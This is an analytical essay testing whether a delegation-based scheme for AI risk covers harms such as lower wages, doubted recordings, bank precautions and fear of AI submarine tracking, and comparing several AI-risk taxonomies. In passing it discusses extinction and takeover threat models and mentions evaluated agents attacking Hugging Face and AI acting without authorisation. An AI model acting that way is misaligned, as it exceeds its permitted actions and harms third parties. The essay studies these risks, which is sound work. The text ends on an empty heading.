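A state that wanted to disarm its rival would have to find nearly all of the hidden weapons at once. If the rival had 50, and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all 50 only 61% of the time. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9% chance for each. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so even one that escaped could devastate the attacker.

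However, the chances of destroying each weapon may not be independent. If one weakness in the tracking system caused every failure, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon might also have a 99% chance of destroying them all. But nobody could test this in advance. Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author and a former White House official, doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system to have located all of China's weapons.

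The Cold War offers some reassurance. According to Winter-Levy, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines during periods between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. No nuclear war followed, but the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so this does not show what would happen if a state thought it might lose all its nuclear weapons.

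Much depends on how fast the technology changes. Stefanick and Sanchez assume that rivals will have time to respond with quieter submarines, decoys and jamming. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a large enough lead in AI could still put deterrence at risk, although it acknowledges that the attacker would also have to stop the rival from launching as soon as it detected the attack. A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Ten years of research would then produce a century's worth of progress, while navies would still be commissioning submarines designed for slower progress. This thought experiment is not a forecast, but it describes the conditions in which the sceptics would be most likely to be wrong.

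### If nobody used AI to look for weapons

Suppose a state has no AI system looking for its rival's weapons, but the rival believes it does. The rival's threshold for striking is then 0.76 instead of 0.95, and it may put its missiles on higher alert. Nobody has handed anything over to AI, so undoing every hand-over would change nothing. If people didn't believe that AI could find hidden weapons, the threshold would go back to 0.95. The added danger is therefore harm from availability. If Sanchez is right about submarines, part of that danger comes from a capability that doesn't exist, as when the bookkeeper accepted lower pay because of software that was no good.

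As with recordings, the result depends on what people know. If the rival were certain that nobody was using AI to track its weapons, it would have less to fear today, though it might still worry that a state with plenty of sensors could start using AI to analyse the sensor data at short notice. But states keep their surveillance secret, so the rival could hardly be certain.

A state that strikes first because it has located the other side's weapons, by contrast, has to aim at particular places, and if an AI system picked them out, the state has delegated the search to it. Without that system, the state's loss from striking first would again be 95. This part of the danger therefore depends on delegation in the broad sense, even if the system is faulty and the state is wrong to trust it. It need not involve delegation in the narrow sense, because people may still decide whether to launch, although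 a system that identifies which sounds come from submarines greatly influences that decision.

If the submarine-tracking system works properly, it does exactly what its owner wants, and the owner can understand it, instruct it and switch it off. None of this helps the state whose submarines it tracks, and making the system more accurate would frighten that state even more.

States may also react to research. The American military has been spending more on AI that could track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, according to *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, a news report summarised on the US defence information site DSIAC. The removal test does not remove this research, so other countries could still take it as evidence of what America might be able to do.

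Some of the fear would exist without AI. Lieber and Press wrote mainly about accurate missiles and better sensors, and nuclear powers worried about surprise attacks long before those improvements. Only the fear that AI adds counts as an AI harm, and nobody has measured how large it is.

A state that fears its hidden weapons could be found may delegate more to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less confident states are that they could retaliate, the more likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways, for example by automating their early-warning systems. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it had malfunctioned. If fear of AI tracking led a state to replace officers like Petrov with software, a false alarm could start a war. That war would depend on delegation,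 although the fear that led to it might arise without any.

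## What the cases share, and whether a wider notion of delegation covers them

Most of the six cases involve some ways of causing harm that need delegation and some that don't, so the table lists each way separately. For example, the fear that AI could find a state's hidden weapons needs no delegation, but an attack on weapons that AI has found does. The last column gives the result of the removal test, in which everyone takes back what they have handed to AI but still knows what AI can do.

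| Case | How the harm comes about | Who delegated | Who loses | What remains without the hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A firm could automate but doesn't | Nobody | The worker | All of it |
| Jobs | A firm cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work | Nobody yet | Dismissed staff, and people the firm never hires | All of it, if the firm was using no AI |
| Jobs | AI does the work | Employers | Former staff, and rival firms that lose customers | None |
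| Evidence | People doubt a genuine recording because AI could have faked it | Nobody | Anyone who relies on the recording | All of it, unless people know that nobody is making fakes |
| Evidence | People doubt a genuine recording because AI fakes are common | Forgers | Anyone who relies on the recording | None, once people learn that the fakes have stopped |
| Evidence | Chatbots write good application letters for everyone | Other applicants | Able freelancers | Some suspicion, which should fade |
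| Evidence | A detector flags honest essays | The school | Innocent students | Teachers' own suspicions |
| Similarity | Many employers screen applicants with one system | Employers | Suitable applicants whom every employer rejects | None |
| Similarity | Writers and researchers use AI for ideas or analysis | The writers and researchers | Readers, and topics that researchers neglect | Little |
| Similarity | People pick up AI's words from each other | Other people | Groups that need independent opinions | Habits that people have already formed |
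| Cyber security | A bank prepares for attackers who could use AI | Nobody | The bank | All of it |
| Cyber security | Attackers use AI, or people send in flaws that AI found | Attackers and the people reporting flaws | Victims of attacks, and software maintainers | Little |
| Nuclear weapons | A state fears that AI could find its weapons | Nobody | Everyone a war would harm | All of it |
| Nuclear weapons | A state strikes because AI has found its rival's weapons | The attacking state | Everyone a war would harm | None |

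### Three groups of harm

Five of the 14 harms need no delegation: the lower wage, the early job cuts, the doubt about recordings that AI could have faked, the bank's precautions and the threatened state's fear. In four of these, somebody reacts to what someone else could do with AI. The exception is the early job cuts, where the insurer stops hiring clerks because of what it plans to do with AI itself. In all five, a false belief about AI can do as much harm as a true one.

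If people were certain that nobody was using AI, only some of these harms would end. People would believe a genuine recording again, but the bank would still need its defences. The bookkeeper's wage would not recover either, because the firm is already not using its software.

In a second group of cases, the people harmed delegated nothing, but somebody else did. They include the clerks whose work software now does, the able freelancers who lose jobs to people with AI-written letters, the students wrongly flagged by a detector, and the maintainers of curl. Most of the harm to them would end if those who delegated took their tasks back.

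In a third group, people handed over a task but kept the decision. Writers asked GPT-4 for story ideas but chose what to write, and an admiral may let software search for submarines but still decide whether to attack. These harms involve delegation only in the broad sense. They overlap with the harms to outsiders, because what someone delegated doesn't determine who suffers. For example, an applicant can lose out at ten firms because ten managers read the same AI ranking before each made their own decision.

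One could widen the notion of delegation in several ways to fit all of these harms into the four-way scheme. A wider notion is useful only if it places each harm it covers in a definite combination, such as single/single or multi/multi. It must also leave some AI harms out, because if every AI harm counted as delegation by definition, calling a harm "delegation" would give no information about it.

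### Counting tasks as well as decisions

Counting tasks as delegation widens the term only for people who limit it to handing over decisions. Critch and Krueger included tasks from the start, and their broad sense covers the story ideas, the shared ranking, the submarine search and the flagged essays.

There is also a good reason to count them, since a task usually brings some decisions with it. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a theory of how people and software agents cooperate, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) distinguish closed from open delegation. In closed delegation, the person specifies the task completely and expects the agent only to carry it out. In open delegation, the person specifies a result or a general action, and the agent works out the rest. They argue that delegating to an autonomous agent always involves some openness,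 because the agent must at least monitor and adapt what it is doing. Even an agent told to act if some condition holds has to check the condition.

Current AI agents get much more discretion than that. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), on what users expect of such agents, notes that people who hand over a task also hand over considerable authority over how to do it. Even software that only listens for submarines makes a small decision each time it classifies a sound, and the admiral sees only the results.

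The usual warnings about delegating decisions therefore apply to delegating tasks too. *Behavioural feasible set* cites a result by the economist Wouter Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the delegate's preferences are close enough to those of the person in charge. A ranking system that puts less weight on a steady character than the manager would can lead the manager to a worse decision, even though the manager still makes it.

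If delegation includes handing over tasks, these harms fit the scheme fairly neatly. One state with one tracking system is single/single delegation, and ten employers with one ranking system are multi/single. The writers who all used GPT-4 are also multi/single, unless each writer's conversation counts as a separate system, as Critch and Krueger's definition would allow. The wider notion still leaves out the bookkeeper's firm, which has handed over neither a decision nor a task.

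### Counting delegation that has not happened

The bookkeeper's pay falls because the firm could delegate the work, so one might say delegation explains the harm. If possible delegation counts, the five harms that need no actual delegation would no longer be exceptions.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory may seem to support this, because it includes a form of delegation in which nobody hands anything over. In what they call weak delegation, one party exploits what another is going to do anyway, without any agreement, request or influence. For example, a gardener who stops watering a flower bed because the neighbour's sprinkler reaches it has weakly delegated the watering, though the neighbour may not know about it.

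Falcone and Castelfranchi give six conditions for weak delegation. The delegator must:

1. have the goal that the task gets done;
2. believe that the other party is able to do it;
3. believe that the other party will do it in time;
4. prefer to have the other party do it;
5. aim to get it done through the other party;
6. aim not to do it personally.

They call the first four conditions the potential for relying on somebody, and the last two the decision to do so. Weak delegation requires all six.

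The bookkeeper's firm doesn't even meet the first four conditions. It wants someone to keep the books and believes the software could do it, but it prefers the bookkeeper and doesn't expect the software to do the work. The firm benefits from the software only as an alternative to the bookkeeper, and its plan doesn't depend on the software.

The insurer comes much closer. It wants the claims that arrive in three years to be processed, expects software to do this by then, prefers the software to clerks, and has stopped hiring because it is relying on the software. This meets all six conditions, except that the software doesn't exist yet. On this theory, then, some job losses that occur before any hand-over involve weak delegation. The removal test misses this because it takes back tasks but leaves plans in place.

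The conditions all describe the mind of the person who delegates, so they fit the other three harms badly, because in those harms someone else holds the harmful belief. The bank believes that an attacker could use AI, but it doesn't want the attack, and the attacker may never have thought of using AI. The viewer who doubts a recording isn't planning to fake one, and the state that fears for its submarines isn't the one that would search for them.

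Stricter accounts of delegation exclude unused AI more clearly. Falcone and Castelfranchi define strict delegation as requiring an agreement, in which the other party knows about the task, accepts it and commits to doing it. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, the parties settle roles, monitoring and the limits of the delegate's authority before the work starts. They also suggest carrying out tasks directly when they are so short, certain and unimportant that arranging to delegate them isn't worthwhile. They thus treat choosing not to delegate as an alternative to delegation, and software that nobody uses has received neither authority nor responsibility.

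Even setting these theories aside, counting possible delegation as delegation would make the word far too broad. Households that fill in their tax returns by hand although software could do it would count as delegating, and the word would no longer distinguish them from households that use the software.

A narrower rule would count possible delegation only when it changes what somebody does. This leaves out the 100 households and includes all five harms, but it doesn't reliably assign each harm to a combination. The bookkeeper's case might be single/single, since one firm could use one program. The bank can't say how many attackers there might be or how many systems they would use, and the person who might have faked a recording may not exist. If Sanchez is right that AI is very unlikely to expose submarines, a state might fear a system that nobody can build. That case would have one stakeholder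 and no system. The combinations would then describe what people imagine about AI, and there would be no system for anyone to understand, instruct or control.

### Counting harm to outsiders

The scheme can include people harmed by somebody else's delegation, without a new definition, if it records who was harmed as well as who delegated. It would then cover the replaced clerks, the able freelancers, the victims of AI-assisted attacks and most of the burden on curl.

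Each of these harms fits a definite combination of delegators and AI systems if we count only the people who delegate. When a gang has one AI system search a bank's software, that is single/single delegation. When insurers replace their clerks with several different AI products, that is multi/multi. If victims counted too, the pedestrian would change Uber's fatal crash from single/single to multi/single, although the company, the car and the task were the same. It is clearer to count the delegators and name the victims separately.

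Critch and Krueger expected some effects on outsiders in multi/multi delegation, where they write that interactions between people and machines may cross personal property lines or state borders. Preventing harm in those cases, they add, may take more than combining the existing ways that people, or machines, deal with each other. But a single company with a single system can also harm a stranger, so outsiders matter in all four combinations.

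Delegation based on contracts can easily overlook outsiders. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, responsibility passes along the chain of agreements. One agent might give work to a second, which gives part of it to a third. If the third makes a costly mistake, the first holds the second liable, and the second seeks compensation from the third. The pedestrian has no contract with any of them. Tomašev and colleagues also propose points in long chains where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person in charge for new authority. This protects the user who gave the original instruction, but not necessarily the people affected by the result.

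Tomašev and colleagues do recognise harm to people other than the user. They cite research that links worse jobs, stress and health risks to systems like those ride-hailing companies use to assign work to drivers and measure their performance. They conclude that this kind of delegation currently ignores human welfare and long-term effects on society. The software here gives tasks to people, and the four combinations have no name for delegation in that direction. Still, the company first delegated the management of drivers to the software, so the harm fits the scheme as single/single delegation.

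A scheme that counts harm to outsiders still leaves out the bookkeeper's lower wage, because nobody else's delegation caused it. If other firms in town automate and the bookkeeper can get less work elsewhere, the scheme does cover the further fall in pay that results.

### Treating society as one stakeholder

The widest notion of delegation treats society as the stakeholder and the AI industry as the system. One might argue that society has let the industry develop AI, so any harm from AI is delegation gone wrong. This notion would cover all 14 harms.

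Critch and Krueger's definitions offer some support, because they allow an AI system to consist of parts from competing companies. An industry also includes people and offices, but one could treat all of its software as a single system.

Society is harder to treat as a single stakeholder, because a stakeholder has to be united enough to resemble one person. Critch and Krueger point out that people disagree a lot about what it would mean for AI to serve all of humanity, but widely agree that human extinction would be bad. So society may be united enough about extinction, but it is not united about pay, since the firm gains exactly the 10 that the bookkeeper loses. In a nuclear crisis, both governments may want to avoid war, but they are rivals and nobody decides for both of them.

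If society instead counts as many stakeholders, every harm becomes multi/single, or multi/multi if one counts the systems separately. Either way, all 14 harms fall into the same combination, so the scheme no longer sorts them.

It is also unclear what task society has handed over. Allowing companies to sell AI is not the same as asking them to lower a bookkeeper's pay, just as a town that lets a nightclub open has not asked it to keep the neighbours awake. Applying the removal test would mean withdrawing society's permission, which would close the industry and remove the capability. The bookkeeper's wage would recover, but only because the software was gone, so the test could no longer distinguish the effects of delegation from the effects of AI existing at all.

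Treating society as the delegator can also hide what went wrong. Critch and Krueger describe a future in which people set up companies run entirely by AI. The companies come to sustain an economy without humans, and no human institution is responsible for creating it. Each founder delegated the running of a company, but nobody decided to hand over the economy. Saying that society delegated it would imply a decision that nobody made, and the lack of such a decision is a large part of the danger.

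The same problem arises when AI systems do things nobody asked for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists delegation as only one way AI can have serious effects, alongside unauthorised operations and indirect influence through other people. If society had delegated everything to the industry, even an unauthorised attack by an AI agent would count as delegated work.

### If everyone had perfect command of their own AI systems

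Suppose everyone who uses AI has the three capacities Critch and Krueger consider essential: they fully understand their own systems, can tell them exactly what to do and can always stop them. If delegation were the root of a harm, one might expect these capacities to prevent it.

Understanding the AI systems better would prevent some of the harms. A school that understood its detector would know how often it flags honest students and would not treat a flag as proof. OpenAI could have kept the agents it was evaluating from attacking Hugging Face. People would stop sending the curl project reports of flaws that don't exist. The insurer might avoid cutting jobs too early if it knew what its software would be able to do, though that would require understanding a system that nobody has built yet.

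Many other harms would continue. The bookkeeper's wage would stay at 60, because the firm's control of its software was never the problem. Even perfectly accurate reports could overwhelm the few people who maintain curl. In the layoff trap, each firm would still gain by automating, even though they all knew they would end up worse off. Employers who share a screening algorithm would each still have a reason to use it, even if they understood it better.

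Some harms would get worse if the AI worked better. Forgers would make more convincing recordings, and applicants who can't do the job would send better cover letters. Criminals would waste less time on attacks that fail. A state that could rely on its tracking system would have more reason to strike first, so its rival would have more to fear.

It might help if people also understood other people's systems. Critch and Krueger raise the research question of how one party can understand another's AI system while respecting the owner's privacy. A state that could inspect its rival's tracking system and found that it didn't work would have less reason to fear an attack. But if the system did work, the inspection would confirm the fear. Likewise, a bookkeeper who learned that the software was useless could hold out for 70, while one who learned that it would earn the firm 20 would still settle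 for 60. Understanding another party's system therefore removes only the harm that comes from mistakes about it. It doesn't settle doubts about a recording, because a viewer can know exactly what video generators can do and still not know whether somebody used one to make it.

### Making the people affected stakeholders

A defender of the scheme would do better to propose giving the people affected a say than to stretch the word "delegation". The bookkeeper is an outsider only because the firm alone decides about the software. If the two decided together, the bookkeeper would be a stakeholder too.

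Critch and Krueger's report supports this reply in several places. They define a stakeholder as someone who delegates, but their discussion of oversight also includes outside stakeholders, who should be able to assess systems they neither built nor own. They treat such oversight as part of multi/multi comprehension. They also expect multi/multi delegation to need new tools for an "algorithmic social contract", an idea they take from Iyad Rahwan, in which AI systems help carry out people's agreements with one another. They use "collaboration" in overseeing AI to mean that the parties exchange reliable information and commitments.

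American film and television writers have negotiated something of this kind. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), was about to start contract talks when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Henerson (2026), in the union's magazine, recalls that AI "loomed as a threat", so the writers were responding largely to what studios might do with it. The union first proposed banning the use of AI to write or rewrite material. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about new technology, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The writers' strike lasted 148 days and ended in September 2023 with a new contract, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

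WGA's *Know Your Rights* lists the contract's main terms on AI:

- AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary material, the contract's term for scripts and similar writing.
- A company that gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script has to treat the writer as the script's first author, and can't pay a mere rewriting fee.
- A company can't require writers to use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the company agrees.
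- A company has to tell writers if any material it gives them contains AI-generated text.
- The companies will meet the union to discuss how they use AI and how they intend to use it.

The duty to disclose and the meetings provide information, and the other terms are commitments, so the contract closely matches what Critch and Krueger mean by collaboration.

The rule about rewriting fees also deals with an unused option. Suppose a studio pays 100 for an original script and 40 for rewriting an existing one. If an AI-generated draft counted as an existing script, the studio could generate one for almost nothing and save 60. It could also use the threat of doing so to get an original script for less. Under the contract it owes 100 either way, so the threat gives it no bargaining power. The bookkeeper's wage recovered in the same way when the firm promised never to use the software.

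The reply therefore defends Critch and Krueger's research programme well, because the study of multi/multi delegation can include rules about who may delegate what, and such rules can prevent harm before anyone delegates anything. It defends the classification less well. A law against burglary may save people the cost of extra locks, but buying a lock is not a burglary. Similarly, rules about delegation can remedy the bookkeeper's loss even though the loss itself involves no delegation.

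### The limits of the writers' success

The writers gained their say because they could stop work together for months, which a bookkeeper negotiating alone can't do. An employer's option to automate also weakens workers in negotiations, even if the employer hasn't used it, so such terms are harder to win for the people who need them. The writers may have benefited from acting early, before studios could credibly threaten to manage without them.

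Even the writers' say is limited and falls well short of a veto. The 2023 contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the union only reserved the right to argue that they may not. The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the earlier protections and requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' work for training a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, according to the WGA. In TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, people with knowledge of the talks said that the studios did not want to set any payment for such licences in this round.

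A union also mainly represents people who already have work. If studios hired fewer new writers because they expected AI to do more, the writers they never hired would have no say in the bargaining. Huetsch's study of older machines suggests this is a real danger, since young workers lost more ground in routine manual jobs where unions were strong.

### Whether the reply works in the other cases

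Avoiding the layoff trap by negotiation would require an agreement among employers, because each firm gains by automating no matter what its own staff have negotiated. But Critch and Krueger warn that collaboration can turn into collusion, and competition law might well forbid rival firms to agree on how many people to replace. A government could instead impose the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest, which doesn't require the firms to agree.

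Students are a much easier group to include. The school, the students and the detector are all known, and the school could agree never to punish anyone based only on a detector's flag. Teachers might still suspect an unusually fluent essay, but students could also negotiate what counts as evidence in such cases.

On Freelancer.com, capable freelancers could press the platform to withdraw its letter-writing tool. That would help only a little if applicants then wrote their letters with ChatGPT, which the platform doesn't control.

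Employers who share a screening system could agree to use different ones, so that a good applicant whom one system overlooks has another chance. They would have to stick to the agreement even though each might do better by switching back. Critch and Krueger also warn that institutions that work closely together can fall into groupthink, and a committee that chose all the employers' systems might make hiring more uniform.

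In cyber security, the reply works for people who want to help. curl's maintainers set conditions when they stopped accepting most security reports for a month, and other maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. But a criminal has no reason to accept such conditions. Even if the bank took part in every discussion about the safe use of AI, it would still have to spend the extra 20,000 a year.

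Doubts about recordings are hard to resolve through negotiation for the same reason. The WGA has endorsed the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026 that would support technical standards for identifying and labelling AI-generated content. Labels would identify some AI-made recordings to viewers, but a forger would avoid them. An unlabelled recording could therefore still be fake, and the bystander who filmed a real bribe would still face doubt.

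Nuclear rivals have sometimes made agreements. Critch and Krueger suggest that a treaty might one day ban AI that would let one group of people dominate another. Such a ban could cover a system for finding all of a rival's weapons, but it would be hard to verify, because a state would have to reveal how well it can track submarines, and its rival could use this information to hide them better. Geist and Lohn's work suggests an agreement to keep fast-arriving missiles away from each other's mobile launchers. This would be easier to verify, and the threatened state would have less to fear from AI tracking even though it had no say over its rival's AI systems.

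## What the delegation scheme claimed to cover, and where other classifications put these harms

Five of the 14 harms still fit none of the four combinations, even if the people affected gain a say in how others use AI. Whether this counts against Critch and Krueger depends on what they used the combinations for.

### What Critch and Krueger sorted by delegation

Critch and Krueger used the four combinations to organise research. They describe 29 directions for technical work and group them by combination, then by whether the work would help people comprehend, instruct or control AI systems. Twelve directions concern single/single delegation and four concern multi/multi. They expected research on one person with one system to help with the more complicated combinations later.

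They sort risks separately, in two lists, and neither list uses the combinations. One list is about AI that humanity could not survive. Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. They then ask how a prepotent system that makes the Earth unsurvivable might come into use:

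1. Did no single team have the main responsibility for developing it? One group might run a system that lacks a key ability, for example, and another might publish an algorithm that supplies it.
2. If one team was responsible, did it fail to see that the system would be unstoppable?
3. If it saw that, did it fail to see that people could not survive the result?
4. If it saw both, did the system come into use without the team's permission?
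5. If not, the team allowed it voluntarily.

Critch and Krueger can fairly call the list exhaustive, because every event in which a deployed AI system makes the Earth unsurvivable fits one of these five answers. But the list covers only those events. A nuclear war that a state started because it feared AI tracking would not be on the list if no AI system took part, even if the resulting nuclear winter killed everyone. They mention nuclear winter as a possible cause of extinction, but separately from AI, the cause they chose to study.

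The other list, which is explicitly not exhaustive, contains four social conditions that make those events more likely: developers neglecting safety as they race each other, AI displacing humans from the economy, people growing weaker in body or mind because of AI, and people failing to discuss extinction risk properly.

Critch and Krueger use "economic displacement" for their scenario of an economy run entirely by AI companies, in which humanity would have nothing left to bargain with. The term sounds like the cases about pay and jobs, and the bookkeeper did lose bargaining power for a similar reason. But in that scenario people have already handed whole companies over to AI, so the danger depends on delegation.

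The entry on discussion is better evidence of how much Critch and Krueger expected the combinations to cover. People might ignore warnings after too many false alarms, or because the warnings remind them of films. The subject might become party-political, or researchers might keep findings secret because they seem too dangerous to share. None of this requires anyone to hand a task to AI, and the technical research that Critch and Krueger organised by delegation doesn't address it. They suggest that social science might help instead.

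They also limit the report to human extinction. They leave out catastrophes with survivors, futures in which people survive but don't flourish, and dangerous technologies that AI might help people invent. They add that leaving out other social and ethical problems is no judgement on their importance. Limiting the report to extinction is enough to exclude the lower wage, the early job cuts, the doubted recording and the bank's costs.

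Critch and Krueger write that they view the relationship between humans and AI systems as one of delegation "throughout this report". This sets a viewpoint for one report and doesn't claim that harm can arise only through delegation. The passage could be read more broadly, because taken literally it leaves no room for AI that affects people without anyone using it.

The five harms show that the four combinations do not cover all AI harms, but Critch and Krueger did not claim that they do. A company would be wrongly treating the combinations as complete if it listed everyone who delegates to its product, found no problem in any combination, and concluded that the product harms nobody. Critch has since co-written two classifications that are meant to be exhaustive, and neither sorts harms by delegation.

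### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms that AI causes on the scale of a whole society. They ask who created the technology and what the creators expected, which gives six types:

- Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group is mainly accountable for creating the technology.
- Bigger than expected: the creators expected no major effect on society.
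- Worse than expected: they expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
- Wilful indifference: they foresaw harm and went ahead without intending it.
- Criminal weaponisation: they intended harm and were not acting for a state.
- State weaponisation: they intended harm and were acting for a state.

Critch and Russell discuss the delegation combinations only in connection with technology that turns out worse than expected. They add there that a plan for AI to benefit society has to consider at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. Their analysis therefore includes outsiders even if they delegate nothing.

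A single bookkeeper's loss would be too small for this classification, but Critch and Russell count harm to individuals once it is widespread enough. Suppose the same software lowers pay across the occupation. The type is "diffusion of responsibility" if many companies developed the software, but if only one did, it could be "wilful indifference" or "worse than expected", depending on what the company foresaw. The bookkeeper gets 60 a day in each case. The type may help to decide whom to hold accountable, but it doesn't identify the unused option that lowered the wage.

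The classification also covers a state's fear of a tracking system that nobody has built. Since no unified group created the system, the fear counts as diffusion of responsibility, like the flash crash. Critch and Russell say they included this type as a hedge in case the other five missed something, so their classification is exhaustive partly because it has a catch-all.

They also warn that an exhaustive classification can be useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. In their view, a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. For diffusion of responsibility, they suggest that regulators monitor how computer systems interact around the world, and that companies report their use of computing much as they report their use of money. Such reports might reveal trading algorithms that were about to cause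 a crash, but the bookkeeper's firm could truthfully report that it had used no AI.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, and classifies them by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. The category for states covers conflicts that escalate because powerful AI exists, and the state need only have meant to kill some people. A nuclear war that began with a fear of AI tracking would fit there if it killed almost everyone. In the paper's example, armies put drones in charge of defending borders, which is delegation, but the category doesn't require it.

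### Sorting 1,725 risks by cause and by field

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sorted the risks by cause and, separately, by field of harm.

Among the risks with enough information to sort by cause, Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% to a decision or action by an AI system and 38% to one by humans. The other 21% arise from people and AI interacting, or have an unclear cause. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The researchers acknowledge that this sorting is a simplification, since many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together.

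All five harms without delegation would probably count as human-caused, because in each one a person or institution acts. An employer offers lower pay, an insurer stops hiring, a viewer disbelieves a recording, a bank buys protection, and a government puts its missiles on alert. But attacks that criminals have AI write would also count as human-caused, so this category doesn't separate harms with delegation from harms without it.

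The 38% is a share of the entries in published frameworks, so a risk that many frameworks mention can count many times. The database doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, so the figure also doesn't measure how much harm people cause.

When Slattery and colleagues sort by field, they use seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. One subdomain, on the loss of human agency, includes people delegating "key decisions" to AI. They treat delegation in this narrow sense as one kind of harm among many, not as the basis for sorting them all.

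The five harms have to go in other subdomains, whose descriptions often don't quite fit. The subdomain on inequality and employment refers to the "widespread use" of AI, but the bookkeeper's firm has avoided using it. The description of cyberattacks begins with "using AI systems", but the bank is preparing for attackers who may never use AI. The subdomain on the devaluation of human effort fits the lower wage better. It refers to AI systems "capable of creating economic or cultural value" that disrupt an economy built on human work, and a system can have that capability without anybody using it. But the same subdomain also includes cultural homogenisation, which mostly does depend on use.

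### Systemic and structural risks in two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Lower pay and early job cuts fit under labour-market effects, since they need neither malice nor malfunction. Computer Weekly's summary of this part describes a disagreement between people who expect new jobs to make up for the losses and people who think widespread adoption would reduce both employment and wages. Both sides in this summary are arguing about AI that firms adopt, so harm from AI that a firm could use but never does could still go unnoticed.

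Doubt about genuine recordings is harder to classify. The report puts manipulation and criminal uses of AI-generated content under malicious use, but a viewer who wrongly suspects a fake has no bad intentions. The bank's precautions are hard to classify for the same reason. None of the eight headings in the chapter on risks is about nuclear deterrence. The 2026 edition deliberately covers less than the previous one, concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaving out topics such as bias, privacy and copyright.

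The table shows the closest place for each of the five harms, judging by the published definitions.

| Harm without delegation | By accountability | By field of harm in the MIT database | By misuse, malfunction or systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pay | Depends on who made the software and what they foresaw | Devaluation of human effort | Systemic: labour market |
| Job cuts before AI can do the work | Diffusion of responsibility, if nobody has made the software | Inequality and employment | Systemic: labour market |
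| Doubt about genuine recordings | Diffusion of responsibility, since many companies make video generators | Loss of a shared reality | Malicious use, though the viewer has no malice |
| A bank's extra precautions | Diffusion of responsibility, since attackers could use many systems | Cyberattacks | Malicious use, though there may be no attacker |
| A state's fear for its hidden weapons | Diffusion of responsibility, if nobody has made the tracking system | Competition between states | No heading |

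The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a separate area for "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", whose effects on employment and education build up slowly. Lower pay would fit there, as would schools no longer setting essays because students could use AI. The report excludes military uses of AI, so it doesn't cover the nuclear case.

The World Internet Conference also bases its analysis partly on records of AI incidents. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. This may be broad enough to include the bookkeeper's case, since it covers harm caused indirectly by developing a system. But a pay negotiation that ends at 60 instead of 70 is unlikely to appear in any record of incidents, and the bookkeeper may not even know that the software affected the result.

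### Harms in which AI is only part of the cause

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Clarke and Whittlestone, includes the category that most closely matches the five harms, "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". All five fit it because the last step in each is something people do, such as making a lower offer or raising a nuclear alert.

Clarke and Whittlestone give five examples. AI might make misinformation cheaper to produce, speed up research that helps people build dangerous weapons, expose states' nuclear forces, make surveillance more worthwhile, or help large companies dominate their markets. Several of these involve delegation. When a propagandist has a language model write false stories, the immediate cause of harm may be readers' loss of trust, but the propagandist has delegated the writing. The category is therefore broader than harm without delegation, because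 it depends on the last step before the harm, whereas the removal test applies to every step.

Krueger, who helped to devise the delegation scheme, welcomed this category. In a comment listed on his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he called the distinction between these risks and AI risks with structural causes "quite valuable" and said he hoped people would adopt it widely. He didn't mention the four combinations, so the comment doesn't show that he thought they needed extending. But he did see a use for a category that could include harms they leave out.

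In the same comment, Krueger objected to describing Uber's fatal crash simply as an accident, because the engineers had probably realised that switching off the brake made the car less safe. He later recommended a scale from law that runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accident. The scale suits the engineers' case, because we can ask what they knew when they acted. It helps less with the bank's precautions, because the attackers it fears may not have done anything.

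Clarke and Whittlestone warn that structure is a perspective rather than a category. This counts against any claim about what share of AI risk is structural, including Krueger's. They allow that one could define structural risks as those in which incentives are especially important, but the boundary would be vague. Clarke later doubted that even this definition was worth making, because malice, incompetence and incentives are usually mixed together.

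The warning applies less strongly to harm without delegation. People can find incentives behind nearly any harm, but they may find no delegation, as in the bookkeeper's case. A class of harms without delegation can therefore have a clearer boundary than a class of structural harms. But the class would often have to include only part of a harm. In the example of the recorded bribe, it would include only seven of the 27 points of lost belief.

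### Leaving the harms out or adding a category

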